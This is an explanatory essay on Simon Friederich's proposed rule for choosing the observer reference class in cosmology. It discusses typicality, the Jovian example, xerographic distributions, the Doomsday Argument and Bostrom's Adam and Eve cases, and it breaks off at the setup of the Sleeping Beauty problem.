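# Simon Friederich's proposed resolution of the observer reference class problem

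## The reference class problem and two earlier answers

The observer reference class problem is an open question in cosmology and the philosophy of probability. In some arguments in both fields, you reason as if you were picked at random from a set of observers, called the observer reference class. The results can change enormously depending on who is in the set. In *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017), Simon Friederich, a philosopher of physics at the University of Groningen, proposed a rule for choosing the set. He was dissatisfied with two earlier proposals, one by the cosmologists Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin and one by the physicists Mark Srednicki and James Hartle.

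The usual starting point is a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), in the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. The world consists of a dungeon with one hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. You are one of the prisoners and you know all this, but you don't know the colour of your cell. Bostrom says you should be 90% confident that it is blue, and most people he asked agreed.

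He supports the answer with a betting argument. Suppose every prisoner has the same confidence q in "blue" and will buy or sell, at price q, a ticket that pays 1 if the cell is blue. If all hundred buy, they pay 100q and collect 90, so the group is sure to lose money if q is above 0.9. If q is below 0.9, a bookmaker can buy the tickets from them and win, so only q = 0.9 avoids a sure loss. The argument works even if no lottery assigned the prisoners to their cells. They might have lived there since birth, so long as they know nothing that hints at the colour.

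Bostrom generalised this into the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the principle that you should reason as if you were a random sample from your reference class. Self-locating indifference means giving equal probability to being each member of the class, which is 1/100 for each prisoner in the dungeon. It implies typicality, the assumption that you are an ordinary member of the class and should expect to observe what most members observe.

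### Why multiverse theories need typicality

Cosmologists took up this sort of reasoning because of the multiverse. In eternal inflation, the rapid expansion of the early universe never stops everywhere at once and keeps producing separate "island universes". String theory allows these to differ in their effective laws and constants. If there are enough island universes, observers with exactly your information exist in many places and go on to see different things, so the theory alone predicts almost nothing about what you will see next.

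Constants that physicists have already measured raise a similar difficulty. In the theory, the cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion of space, varies at random across the island universes. Every value compatible with life occurs somewhere, so it is unclear which measured value would count against the theory.

Assuming that we are typical observers lets the theory make predictions that could turn out false. Garriga and Vilenkin (2008), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, reconstruct a simplified version of the prediction that cosmologists could make in the mid-1990s, before anyone had measured the cosmological constant. Observations had shown that it was at most about four times the density of matter. Below that limit, the distribution over observers was roughly flat, so about 5% of them would find a value under 0.2 times the matter density. Someone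 who assumed she was typical could therefore predict with 95% confidence that the value would be higher than that. Without the assumption, the same calculation shows only that each value is observed somewhere.

The predictions of a multiverse theory depend on which observers one counts. Cosmologists cannot count observers in other universes, so they use a proxy, such as the matter in giant galaxies. Friederich cites work by Starkman and Trotta in which the predicted cosmological constant changes dramatically with the choice of proxy.

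In the dungeon, the choice of reference class makes no difference. Bostrom considers a version with polar bears in ten of the blue cells. Whether or not bears count as observers, you know you are not one, so you rule out those ten cells and get a probability of 80/90 that you are in a blue cell. The choice starts to matter when rival theories imply different numbers of observers.

### The Jovians

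Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, supplied the standard example in this debate. It compares two theories of life in the solar system, before anyone has looked for life on Jupiter. In one theory, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and far outnumber humans, while in the other Jupiter is uninhabited.

Suppose that Jovians, if they exist, outnumber humans 99 to 1, and that the two theories start with even odds. If your reference class includes Jovians, the chance that a random member is human is 1/100 if Jovians exist and 1 if they don't. Learning that you are human then multiplies the odds that Jovians exist by 1/100, so the probability drops from 1/2 to 1/101. If your reference class excludes Jovians, every member is human on either theory, so learning that you are human leaves the probability at 1/2. (One line in Friederich's paper has the inequality between the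 two populations backwards; the Jovian population is the larger one.)

So the answer to a question of biology and planetary science seems to depend on which beings we choose to count in the reference class. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, runs the example with a population over 99% Jovian, gets a probability under one percent, and objects that this is a very strong conclusion to reach about the universe without looking at it. Yet it is hard to justify excluding the Jovians, who are by hypothesis sentient and intelligent. Rocks are easy to exclude, and Bostrom does so because nobody could be unsure whether he is the man in one room or the rock in the next. His doubtful cases include chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who cannot follow the probabilistic argument, and angels.

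One way to stop the Jovians from vanishing is to add a second principle. According to the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. The Jovian theory implies a hundred times as many observers as its rival, so the bare fact that you exist raises its odds from 1:1 to 100:1. Then you notice that you are human, which has probability 1/100 on the Jovian theory, and the odds return to 1:1. Garriga and Vilenkin give this calculation, though they adopt SIA only for the sake of argument and call it controversial. (Its best-known embarrassment is the "presumptuous philosopher", who is nearly certain of a populous cosmology before seeing any data.)

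SIA does not specify who counts as an observer. This makes no difference in the Jovian case, because including the Jovians adds a hundredfold boost and a hundredfold penalty, which cancel, and excluding them removes both. But SIA only changes the relative weights of theories, so it does not help within a single multiverse theory, where the expected value of the cosmological constant still depends on which beings one includes.

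### Observers with identical information

Garriga and Vilenkin thought that the class could be made exact. Ideally, they proposed, it should contain all and only the observers whose information is identical to yours, down to your address and the name of your dog. In an eternally inflating universe there are infinitely many of them. They have no way of telling which one they are, and that is the reason for giving them equal weight. When they carry out a measurement, the class branches into subclasses according to the result, and the probability of a result is the fraction of observers who end up in its subclass. (Fractions of an infinite set depend on how one regulates the infinity. Cosmologists call this the measure problem, and Garriga and Vilenkin set it aside.)

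This proposal does not require a definition of life or intelligence. Chimpanzees and Jovians are outside your reference class because their information differs from yours.

They also describe a case in which a single piece of information about oneself changes the odds. There are equal numbers of large and small civilisations, and nobody has been able to count their populations. Each civilisation has one astronomer, who is about to measure a quantity that happens to match its size. She should expect "large" with probability 1/2, since half of all astronomers live in large civilisations. An ordinary citizen should expect "large" with probability L/(L+S), where L and S are the two population sizes, because most citizens live in large civilisations. With 900 and 100 inhabitants, that is 90%. The astronomer and the citizen know the same facts about the cosmos and differ only in what they know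 about who they are.

Friederich found the proposal helpful but too narrow. Prisoners in different cells will have different memories, but that alone does not make it irrational for each of them to spread her probability evenly over all one hundred cells. If the class includes only exact duplicates, a prisoner in a one-dungeon world is the only member of her class, and the 90% answer loses its justification.

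The complaint is fair against the ideal class, but less so against what Garriga and Vilenkin recommend in practice. They admit that nobody can calculate with full information, and they allow wider classes that ignore whatever has no bearing on the measurement. They propose that we assume we are typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence to the contrary. Under this principle, a prisoner whose memories have no connection with the paint on her door may use all one hundred cells.

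Bostrom had already raised a different worry about very narrow classes in *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of his 2002 book. Suppose two theories each posit three rooms with one man in each. On the first theory two of the men have black beards, and on the second only one does. Each man knows the colour of his own beard, and yours is black. That should favour the first theory by two to one. But if your class contains only people who share all your evidence, then everyone in it has a black beard on both theories, so your beard is no evidence for either. Bostrom was concerned about what this meant for cosmology. With classes this narrow, evidence could never favour one theory over another if both posit a universe big enough to contain some deluded observer for every possible reading. He adds in *Observation Selection Theory Applied* that a class only slightly wider than the minimal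 one avoids this problem.

Garriga and Vilenkin largely avoid this problem because they fix the reference class before the measurement. Men who have not yet looked in the mirror can all have the same information, and two thirds of them will find that they have a black beard if the first theory is true. When physicists have already measured a constant, Garriga and Vilenkin deliberately ignore its known value and widen the class to include all observers who share the remaining information.

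"All the information that matters" is a less precise criterion than "identical information" because it depends on a judgement of relevance. We also belong to the class of intelligent beings in the solar system. Once that class is admissible, the Jovian shift returns, which is why Garriga and Vilenkin needed SIA, or some other adjustment of the prior odds, to deal with it.

### Testing typicality like a theory

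Hartle and Srednicki themselves reject the Jovian calculation. They argue that we have data that we exist, but no evidence that any process selected us at random from humans and Jovians together. They call including the factor for being human without such evidence the selection fallacy. They point out that both of them are human, yet nobody would think of squaring the factor for that reason. Without the factor, the number of Jovians no longer affects the comparison, and the two theories remain equally probable.

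They illustrated the point with a toy universe that runs through N cycles, each either red or blue, with a probability p that observers exist in any given cycle. If we see red, they said, we know for certain only that at least one cycle contains observers who see red. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − p)^R, where R is the number of red cycles. Suppose there are a thousand cycles and p is close to 1. A theory on which all of them are red and a theory on which just one is red then both give our data a probability near 1, so we would learn almost nothing from seeing red about which theory is true.

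Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, replied that the probabilities a theory assigns to all the possible observations ought to sum to one, and that Hartle and Srednicki's don't. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) makes the same objection about the toy universe. With one red cycle, 999 blue ones and p = 0.9, the formula gives 0.9 for red and almost 1 for blue. These can be the probabilities that at least one observer sees each colour, but they can't both be probabilities of what we see, because they sum to more than one. By the paper's calculation, with proper normalisation, the probability of the one-red-cycle theory falls to 1/1001 after a sighting of red.

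By then Srednicki and Hartle had refined their position. In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2010) they separate third-person probabilities, which concern only what the world is like, from first-person probabilities, which also concern which observer in it you are. A physical theory T supplies only the third-person kind. To get from there to what we should expect to see, one has to add a probability distribution over which observer we are. They call it the xerographic distribution, ξ, and they call the pair (T, ξ) a framework. Typicality is then one candidate among many, the ξ that is uniform over some chosen class. They test frameworks with Bayes' theorem:

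P(T, ξ | D₀) = P(D₀ | T, ξ) × P(T, ξ) / Σ P(D₀ | T′, ξ′) × P(T′, ξ′)

The sum runs over all the competing frameworks. D₀ stands for our data, by which they mean everything humanity has on record. They also assume that the prior factorises, P(T, ξ) = P(T) × P(ξ), so that one can hold the theory fixed and compare different assumptions about typicality. If this worked, it would settle the reference class problem by experiment, since the class to use would be the one whose ξ does best.

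Srednicki and Hartle test assumptions of atypicality against typicality because of Boltzmann brains, observers that random fluctuations assemble, complete with false memories. In some cosmologies, Boltzmann brains with our exact data vastly outnumber ordinary observers. If we assume that we are typical of everyone with our data, we should then expect our next observations to be chaotic. If we instead choose a ξ that is zero except near a Big Bang, the same cosmology makes ordinary, checkable predictions. When those predictions come true, Srednicki and Hartle count that in favour of this choice of ξ.

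In *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015), the philosopher of physics Feraz Azhar applied the scheme to a generalised version of the toy universe. He found that, for any fixed theory, the assumption that we are typical of those who see what we see gives the highest likelihood. This is weaker support for the assumption than it seems, because a class that contains only people who see red will always predict red. Srednicki and Hartle had called their own version of the result trivial.

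Azhar's second result counts against assuming that we are typical. In a universe of three cycles, a theory with one red cycle, combined with typicality, gives our data the likelihood p. A theory on which the first two cycles are red, combined with a uniform distribution over the observers in only those two cycles, gives p(2 − p), which is always larger (0.75 against 0.5 when p is one half). Azhar concludes that one should look for the best framework and infer from it how typical we are.

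The example does not fully support the conclusion, because the theory with two red cycles also reaches p(2 − p) under ordinary typicality, so the improvement comes from changing the theory. His argument is stronger where an otherwise good theory cannot acceptably be combined with typicality, as with Boltzmann brains. In *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, Azhar (2016) adds a problem for the scheme itself. Quite different frameworks can predict the same number of dark matter species, and measuring that number would not distinguish between them. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016), which Azhar wrote with Jeremy Butterfield, links the scheme to the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that a failed prediction never shows which of several joint assumptions is wrong.

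Friederich objects more fundamentally that a xerographic distribution can't be tested. If you are unsure of a bent coin's bias, you can spread your probability over several values and learn more from repeated tosses, because the coin has an actual bias. But there is no actual ξ to discover, except the trivial one that gives probability 1 to the person you are. He uses the dungeon to illustrate this. If a prisoner gives some weight to the uniform distribution over all hundred cells and then discovers that her cell is blue, Bayes' theorem leaves that distribution with a positive weight, even though it gives a 10% chance to her cell being red, which she now knows is false. Friederich argues that she should instead update ξ itself by conditioning it on "blue", which gives each blue cell 1/90 and each red cell 0. Someone unsure which of several distributions to use can first average them with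 suitable weights.

An example that neither side worked shows how much the two procedures differ. The prisoner divides her confidence equally between distribution A, which gives blue a probability of 0.9, and distribution B, which gives blue a probability of 0.5. Both distributions are uniform within each colour.

| | Weight before | Blue | Each blue cell | Each red cell | Weight after "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
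| A | 1/2 | 0.9 | 1/100 | 1/100 | 9/14 |
| B | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1/180 | 1/20 | 5/14 |
| Average | | 0.7 | 7/900 | 3/100 | |

The last column shows Srednicki and Hartle's update, which gives 0.45/0.7 for A and 0.25/0.7 for B. Friederich would condition the average on "blue", which gives (7/900)/0.7, or 1/90 per blue cell. A contributes 9/14 of this result and B contributes 5/14. These are the same weights that Srednicki and Hartle get, so their arithmetic does not differ from his.

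The incoherence Friederich describes appears only if the prisoner changes the weights but leaves A and B unchanged, in which case she still gives red a probability of about 24%. If she also conditions A and B on what she has learned, the probability of red drops to zero. Srednicki and Hartle could say they meant this all along, since their formula for future observations sums only over the places where our data occur.

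Friederich has the stronger argument about what the weights mean. A prisoner in a red cell who starts from the same even split and learns her colour ends up with weights of 1/6 for A and 5/6 for B. She and a prisoner in a cell of the other colour agree on every fact about the dungeon, yet they have "tested" the same two assumptions and reached opposite verdicts. If they were testing assumptions about a bent coin, more tosses would eventually bring them to agree. Here, pooling the reports of all hundred prisoners would only return the split of 90 to 10 that everyone knew at the start. A weight of 9/14 reflects how probable A made one prisoner's colour. It gives her no reason to use A's reference class in the next problem, as the empirical solution requires. Friederich therefore tried to base the choice of reference class on what an observer knows before the test.

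## Friederich's rule for choosing the class

Friederich's rule is the background information constraint (BIC). You start from some background information, D₀, and the reference class contains exactly the observers you could be, given D₀. For a prisoner in Bostrom's dungeon who knows only the set-up and her own past, the class is all one hundred prisoners. If a guard tells her that she isn't in any of cells 1 to 10, the class is the other ninety. Friederich argues that spreading your probability over all the prisoners becomes irrational only when something you know lets you rule out being some of them.

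Bostrom came close to this. In the version with polar bears, he counted only the observers whom, for all you know, you might be. *Empirical Confirmation in Multiverse Cosmology* (Sholey 2025) takes this as Bostrom's answer to who belongs in the class. But Bostrom left open whether the bears were members and excluded them afterwards. This order matters when comparing rival theories, because excluding the Jovians afterwards lowers the Jovian theory's odds by a factor of 100. Under BIC, if D₀ already includes the fact that you are human, the Jovians never enter the class.

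BIC determines which candidates get a probability above zero, but not how much each one gets. Friederich therefore adds a neutrality condition, which says that equal probabilities are right only if D₀ does not favour your being one candidate over another. If it does, you keep the same class but assign unequal probabilities. Suppose the prisoner has overheard a guard say that her cell is red, and she knows that he gets colours right three times out of four. She still can't rule out any cell, so the class still has a hundred members. But each red cell should now get three times the probability of each blue one (1/40 against 1/120), so her confidence in "blue" drops from 90% to 75%. Friederich assumes neutrality in the rest of his paper and gives no test for it.

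### What "could possibly be" means

The "could" in the rule concerns knowledge. As Sholey points out about the dungeon, a prisoner need not think she might have been a different person, only that she might be in any of the cells. Even if no human could metaphysically have been a Jovian, that would not exclude Jovians from the reference class of someone who didn't know her species.

Read this way, BIC could become the rule Friederich found too narrow. Suppose D₀ is everything you know, including your memories, and a theory specifies what every observer in the universe remembers. Then you can rule out being anyone whose memories differ from yours. This leaves only the observers with exactly your information, who make up Garriga and Vilenkin's ideal class.

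In the dungeon this doesn't happen, because the description of the dungeon leaves out memories. The prisoner knows that she grew up by the sea, but not which cell holds the prisoner who did, so she can't rule out any cell. If she gets a register of where each cell's occupant grew up, and nobody else grew up by the sea, she can rule out ninety-nine cells. Her class then shrinks to one member, but this is harmless because she now knows which cell is hers.

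Garriga and Vilenkin's ideal class depends on what information the other observers actually have, whether or not you know it, while Friederich's depends on what you can rule out. This difference nearly disappears for multiverse theories, because a big enough multiverse contains many observers with your exact data, and both rules select them if D₀ is everything you know. Friederich's complaint about narrowness is a good one for small worlds described in little detail, but it is much weaker in the cosmology that both papers are about.

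Sholey describes a case that is awkward for any rule about observers. There are a hundred cells, ninety of them blue, and you are the only prisoner. You would presumably still be 90% confident that your cell is blue, though there is only one observer you could be. Sholey concludes that Bostrom's principle is the principle of indifference (equal probabilities wherever you have no reason to favour one possibility) applied to places. Friederich doesn't discuss the case, but he can handle it by treating the hundred possibilities as rival theories, since which cell is occupied is a fact about the world. The 90% then comes from the probabilities of the theories, not from the reference class.

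### The central equation

The reference class depends on the theory as well as on D₀, because you can only be someone who exists. If all you know about yourself is that you are an intelligent being in the solar system, the class is a hundred times as large on the Jovian theory as on its rival. A distribution ξ over humans and Jovians makes no sense on a theory without Jovians. Friederich therefore indexes ξ by theory, writing ξ_T(x | D₀), and drops Srednicki and Hartle's assumption that one can treat theories and distributions as independent.

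In place of that assumption he derives an equation for the probability that theory T is true and that you are observer x. Write P₁ for first-person probabilities and P₃ for third-person ones. By the definition of conditional probability,

P₁(T, x | D₀) = P₁(x | T, D₀) × P₁(T | D₀)

The term P₁(x | T, D₀) is the probability that you are x if T is true, and that is what ξ_T(x | D₀) means. BIC makes it zero for everyone whom D₀ rules out. Under neutrality it is 1/n for each of the n candidates who remain. The term P₁(T | D₀) mentions no particular observer. It concerns only which theory is true, so Friederich identifies it with the third-person probability P₃(T | D₀), and gets

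P₁(T, x | D₀) = ξ_T(x | D₀) × P₃(T | D₀)

Only the last substitution, of P₃(T | D₀) for P₁(T | D₀), makes a substantive assumption, and supporters of SIA reject it. They hold that your existence favours populous theories, so for them P₁(T | D₀) is proportional to n × P₃(T | D₀), and the n cancels the 1/n in ξ. If one theory has a single candidate, another has a hundred, and the two have equal third-person probabilities, Friederich's equation gives the lone candidate a probability of 1/2 and each of the hundred 1/200. SIA gives each of the 101 candidates 1/101, so the populous theory has a probability of 100/101.

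Friederich's remark that T is a third-person matter does not refute SIA, because a supporter of SIA can agree that T is entirely about the world and still think that their own existence is evidence for T. He has independent reasons for avoiding SIA, chiefly the presumptuous philosopher problem.

### The Jovians under the rule

Take the earlier numbers, with Jovians outnumbering humans 99 to 1 if they exist and the two theories at even odds. Suppose first that D₀ is everything you actually know. You know that you are human, and you even know which human, by name and by date and place of birth. There is one candidate on each theory, ξ gives that candidate a probability of 1 on both, and the odds do not move. (If D₀ includes your species but not your name, the result is the same, since the humans together get all the probability on either theory.)

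If we want to know what "I am human" is evidence for, we would naturally remove it from D₀. The Jovians then become candidates, the humans get only 1/100 of the probability under the Jovian theory, and the probability that Jovians exist falls to 1/101, as before.

Friederich accepts this calculation but doubts that anyone can supply its inputs. If you don't know that you are human, do you still know the results from particle accelerators that humans built and operate? If you know some of them, which? The answer could change who is in the class. He also thinks that such a D₀ is so much poorer than our actual knowledge that our ordinary sense of what is plausible is no guide to P₃. The outcome is very sensitive to this:

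| D₀ | Odds on Jovians, given D₀ | Factor for "I am human" | Final probability of Jovians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything we know | 1:1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| "I am human" removed | 1:1 | 1/100 | 1/101 |
| "I am human" removed | 10:1 | 1/100 | 1/11 |
| "I am human" removed | 100:1 | 1/100 | 1/2 |

The worry about accelerators seems overstated, because you can delete "I am human" and keep almost everything else as facts about the world, including that humans built an accelerator and what they measured with it. A being that had read a human encyclopedia but did not yet know its own species would be in roughly this position.

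The worry about prior odds is more serious. Once the Jovians are in the class, Bayes' theorem implies that learning you are human divides the odds on their existence by 100. So if even odds are right for someone with all our knowledge, then 100:1 was right for the reader of the encyclopedia. The argument against the Jovians combines odds based on everything we know with a reference class that suits someone who knows much less.

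This diagnosis creates a problem for Friederich, because 100:1 is exactly the boost that SIA gives. When the reader of the encyclopedia learns that it is human, it learns nothing new about the world, since humans exist on both theories. If P₃ depended only on facts about the world, it would stay the same, and the central equation would give conflicting answers for the two choices of D₀. So P₃ must also depend on facts about who the reader is. A supporter of SIA can then put the boost into P₃ and accept the equation after all.

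Friederich avoids this problem by not assigning any odds given the poorer D₀. That is consistent, but then BIC alone doesn't block the argument against the Jovians. He also has to judge that our even odds apply given our full knowledge, which is reasonable because nobody has practice in setting odds without knowing what species they are.

### Setting a known measurement aside

Using everything you know to choose the reference class works for the Jovians but not for the cosmological constant. If D₀ includes the constant's measured value, then the constant has that value for everyone in the class, whatever the theory, so predicting it cannot count in favor of any theory.

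Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. By Bayes' theorem, a fact you already give probability 1 can't raise the probability of anything. Yet old facts do support new theories. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit strongly supported Einstein's theory of gravity, even though astronomers had known about it for decades. One remedy is to ask how probable the fact would be for someone who didn't know it. For the cosmological constant, this means removing the measured value from D₀, much as Garriga and Vilenkin did, and checking whether our value is typical of what the resulting candidates find.

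Ruyant (2024), in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, sees nothing wrong with evaluating new models in light of old evidence. He argues that the line between background and evidence is arbitrary for the calculation, because the probability of a theory given your total knowledge is the same wherever you draw the line, if your priors and likelihoods are consistent.

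He sees a danger in setting the priors. A study of whether smoking causes lung cancer might recruit its subjects in a hospital, where half of them turn out to smoke. If you treat that proportion as background and then give the two hypotheses equal priors, you leave out an update, because smokers are more likely to end up in hospital if smoking causes cancer. Ruyant advises counting as evidence anything whose likelihood depends on which theory is true, and keeping in the background what you need to derive likelihoods at all.

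By that standard, the value of the cosmological constant clearly belongs with the evidence. It is less clear what else must be removed from D₀. The supernova observations that led astronomers to the value have to go too, because you could recover it from them. You could then choose to keep in D₀ the fact that you live in a giant galaxy, or that you are made of carbon compounds, or only that you are an observer of some kind.

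What D₀ includes can greatly affect how well a theory fits our measurements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory implies two equally common kinds of universe. A universe with a low cosmological constant contains 9 million human-like observers and 1 million others, while one with a high constant contains 1 million human-like observers and 89 million others. We measured the low value. If D₀ includes being human-like, 90% of the candidates find a low value, so the theory does well. If D₀ leaves that out, only 10% do, and our measurement counts against the theory.

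Friederich offers two rough guidelines. First, it should be feasible to determine, for every theory you want to test, which observers you could be and how many of them there are. Second, you should be able to give reasons for the third-person probability you assign to each theory, given D₀. Both guidelines count against the D₀ that includes Jovians among the observers you could be. In the invented example, they favour keeping "human-like", since nobody knows how to count the other kinds. But that reason is practical, and it doesn't show that 10% is the wrong answer to its own question.

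Friederich concedes that there is probably no single best recipe for choosing D₀. He calls even the counting a "Gargantuan challenge", because it requires predicting complex phenomena in universes whose effective laws differ radically from ours.

### Has the ambiguity only moved?

A critic can object that Friederich has only moved the ambiguity from the choice of class to the choice of D₀. Instead of arguing about whether to put the Jovians in the class, cosmologists can now argue about whether to put "I am human" in D₀, and the answers still differ by a factor of 100. Friederich replies that BIC uniquely identifies the right class, at least in principle, once you have fixed D₀.

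The reply has some merit, because the class and the prior odds now depend on the same D₀, so you can't change one without reconsidering the other. A cosmologist who widens the class must explain what odds would suit someone who knew that little. There are also better reasons for choosing a particular D₀ than for drawing the boundary around "observers" in a particular place. If you want to predict your next observation, you have nothing to set aside, so you use everything you know, and that determines the class without your having to decide whether chimpanzees count as observers.

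It is much less convincing for constants that physicists have already measured, which were the main reason cosmologists wanted a reference class. Ruyant points out that the line between background and evidence does change the result if you compare only how probable two theories make the evidence (the ratio is called a Bayes factor). When cosmologists ask whether our cosmological constant is typical on a given theory, they are asking for one of those probabilities. So two cosmologists could agree on every fact, both follow BIC, and still disagree about whether the theory passed, as with the 90% and the 10% above. The difference would cancel in the final probability of the theory if each of them had well-founded priors for her own D₀, but nobody has such priors for a multiverse.

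Friederich later claimed only a formal resolution, titling the relevant section of *Multiverse Theories* (2021) "The Reference Class Problem (Formally) Resolved". In the next chapter, *Testing Multiverse Theories* (2021), he adds that cosmologists must choose a measure and an observer proxy before they can apply BIC. He worries that they will make these choices, often unintentionally, in whatever way gives the results they would like. Social scientists call this latitude "researcher degrees of freedom".

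In *Are we living in a multiverse* (2020), a post for his publisher's blog, Friederich says more bluntly that modelling and counting observers leaves so much freedom that one can derive almost arbitrary "predictions". *Holistic Versus Fragmented Multiverses* (2025) quotes his conclusion from the book that such predictions would be "hopelessly unreliable". The choices he lists there as open to bias include the "cosmic background conditions", the measure and the proxy.

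Friederich thinks the multiverse theories with the best chance of a successful test are those in which all the universes are alike in many testable respects. If every universe has the same cosmological constant, every observer who measures it correctly will find the same value, so the prediction doesn't depend on who is in the reference class.

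## The Doomsday Argument and Sleeping Beauty under the rule

The Doomsday Argument has the same structure as the argument against the Jovians, with people of the distant future in the Jovians' place. If humanity spreads to other planets and lasts for millions of years, almost everyone will live long after you, so you are an extraordinarily early human. If humanity dies out soon, your birth rank (your place in the order of births) is ordinary. Supporters of the argument conclude that early extinction is more probable than the usual evidence suggests. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book, Bostrom reports that the physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it, and that the philosopher John Leslie was the first to state it clearly in print, in 1989.

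Hansen (2023), in *Existential Bias*, reduces the argument to two possibilities. Either one trillion humans will ever live or two trillion will, and the ordinary evidence makes these equally probable. By SSA, your chance of being among the first trillion is 1 if the total is one trillion and 1/2 if it is two. When you learn that you are among the first trillion, the probability of the smaller total becomes

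(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

The shift is much bigger if the totals are further apart. Bostrom takes totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, a starting probability of 5% for the smaller one, and a birth rank of about 60 billion. Learning your rank then raises the 5% to about 98%. Leslie emphasised that the argument only shifts probabilities, so someone who began extremely confident of a long future could remain fairly confident.

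In Bostrom's account, you base the starting 5% on the empirical evidence while ignoring your birth rank. Friederich's rule raises the question of whether anyone can do that.

### Forgetting the date

Friederich discusses the Doomsday Argument in *Puzzles of Self-Locating Belief*, a chapter of his 2021 book. According to the chapter's summary, BIC lets us avoid the argument's conclusion.

Applied to Hansen's numbers, the rule works much as it did for the Jovians. If D₀ is everything you know, it includes the date and roughly how many people have lived before you. There is one person you could be on either hypothesis, so the odds stay even. If you remove the date from D₀, along with everything that would reveal it, you could be any of one trillion people on one hypothesis and any of two trillion on the other. Learning that you are among the first trillion then halves the odds on the larger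 total. Where you end up depends on where you started:

| Probability of the smaller total, date unknown | After learning you are in the first trillion |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/5 | 1/3 |

So the Doomsday Argument works only if even odds are right for someone who has no idea when in human history she lives. But we estimate extinction risk knowing the date and which disasters haven't happened yet.

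The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks had made much the same point years earlier. Dieks (2001), in *The Probability of Doom*, called the argument "formally valid, but ineffective", because it relates one probability to another without determining what either should be. Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, added that our ordinary probability judgements already reflect our place in history. We can use a scientific probability to predict an event because we know we live a certain time before the event might happen. If we forgot the date, our degrees of belief should change drastically, and learning it again would cancel the change.

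Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2100 and ending humanity after a total of one trillion births. Someone who knows that 2100 is still to come should assign a probability of 1/2 to that total. Someone who has lost track of the century should assign it a lower probability, because she may be living after 2100, in which case the asteroid missed.

Bostrom objects to Dieks's argument in a note on the paper in his online *Anthropic Preprint Archive*. He agrees that one can adjust the starting probabilities until the final ones look normal, but says that the result then has to agree with SIA, and he calls Dieks "a closet supporter of SIA". Dieks insists that his conclusion follows without SIA.

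Bostrom is right that SIA recommends giving 1/3 to one trillion people and 2/3 to two trillion if the ordinary evidence favors neither. But Dieks can reach the same numbers by starting with the odds for someone who knows the date, which experience supplies, and working back to what they imply for someone who has forgotten it. A supporter of SIA starts from the bare fact of existing and works forward. The two procedures give the same results here because we know the date, but they can give different ones when nobody knows where she stands among all the observers there will ever be.

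### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

The chapter on the Doomsday Argument also discusses stranger cases that Bostrom devised to challenge SSA. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, he imagines that Adam and Eve are the only two people so far, and that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. If they remain childless, they are certain to be the first two humans, but if Eve conceives, SSA gives them a probability of less than one in a billion of being the first two among more than two billion. Even if the chance of pregnancy is about 1/2 on ordinary medical grounds, SSA reduces it to less than one in a billion.

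In the next case, Adam is tired of hunting. The chance that a wounded deer will limp past the cave on a given morning is one in ten thousand. He and Eve, who now have a foolproof way of conceiving, form a firm intention to have a child unless a deer appears. If no deer appears, Adam's early birth rank is a one-in-a-billion coincidence. With those figures, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 that a deer will come, so Adam can wait for one instead of hunting. Eve can apply the same reasoning to a deck of cards that Adam shuffled earlier in the morning. If they resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top, they can be almost certain that it is.

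Adam's intention seems to summon the deer, and Eve's seems to reach into the past. This is why Friederich speaks of "anomalous causal powers". If Adam formed the intention on some mornings and not on others, he should expect deer on exactly the mornings when he formed it. (He would have to plan for an absurd number of descendants, about 10⁴⁰ for ten mornings.)

Bostrom argues that SSA doesn't give Adam any powers. It gives him reason to expect a deer, but he would almost certainly be wrong. Somebody outside the reference class who knew the same facts about the world would still put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand. For Adam, his choice is evidence of the deer but not a cause of it, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain. The fact that SSA misleads the first two humans doesn't discredit it, since the same reasoning misleads the ten prisoners in red cells in the dungeon.

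This answers the charge of magic, but Adam is still supposed to stay at home and wait for his dinner, which Bostrom himself found deeply counterintuitive. The result is just as odd when the chances come from physics, as in Bostrom's "Quantum Joe" example. Joe, alone in the cosmos, builds a device that has a one-in-ten chance of producing a zero, and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him if it produces anything else. Under SSA, Joe should be more than 99% confident of a zero. Bostrom concluded that we should allow narrower reference classes than "all observers", and developed such a theory in his next chapter.

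Under BIC, Adam uses a narrow reference class because he knows that he is Adam. Adam is the only person he could be, whether or not he has descendants, so his ordinary estimate of one in ten thousand stands. To get the other answer, he would have to forget which human he is while keeping an estimate that he made as a hunter who knew he was one of the first two people. The same reasoning applies to Joe, who knows before he presses the button that he is the original.

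### Sleeping Beauty

Full information helps less when someone doesn't know where she is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

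"Halfers" say 1/2, because that was the right answer on Sunday and she has learned nothing relevant since. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of all awakenings would follow heads.

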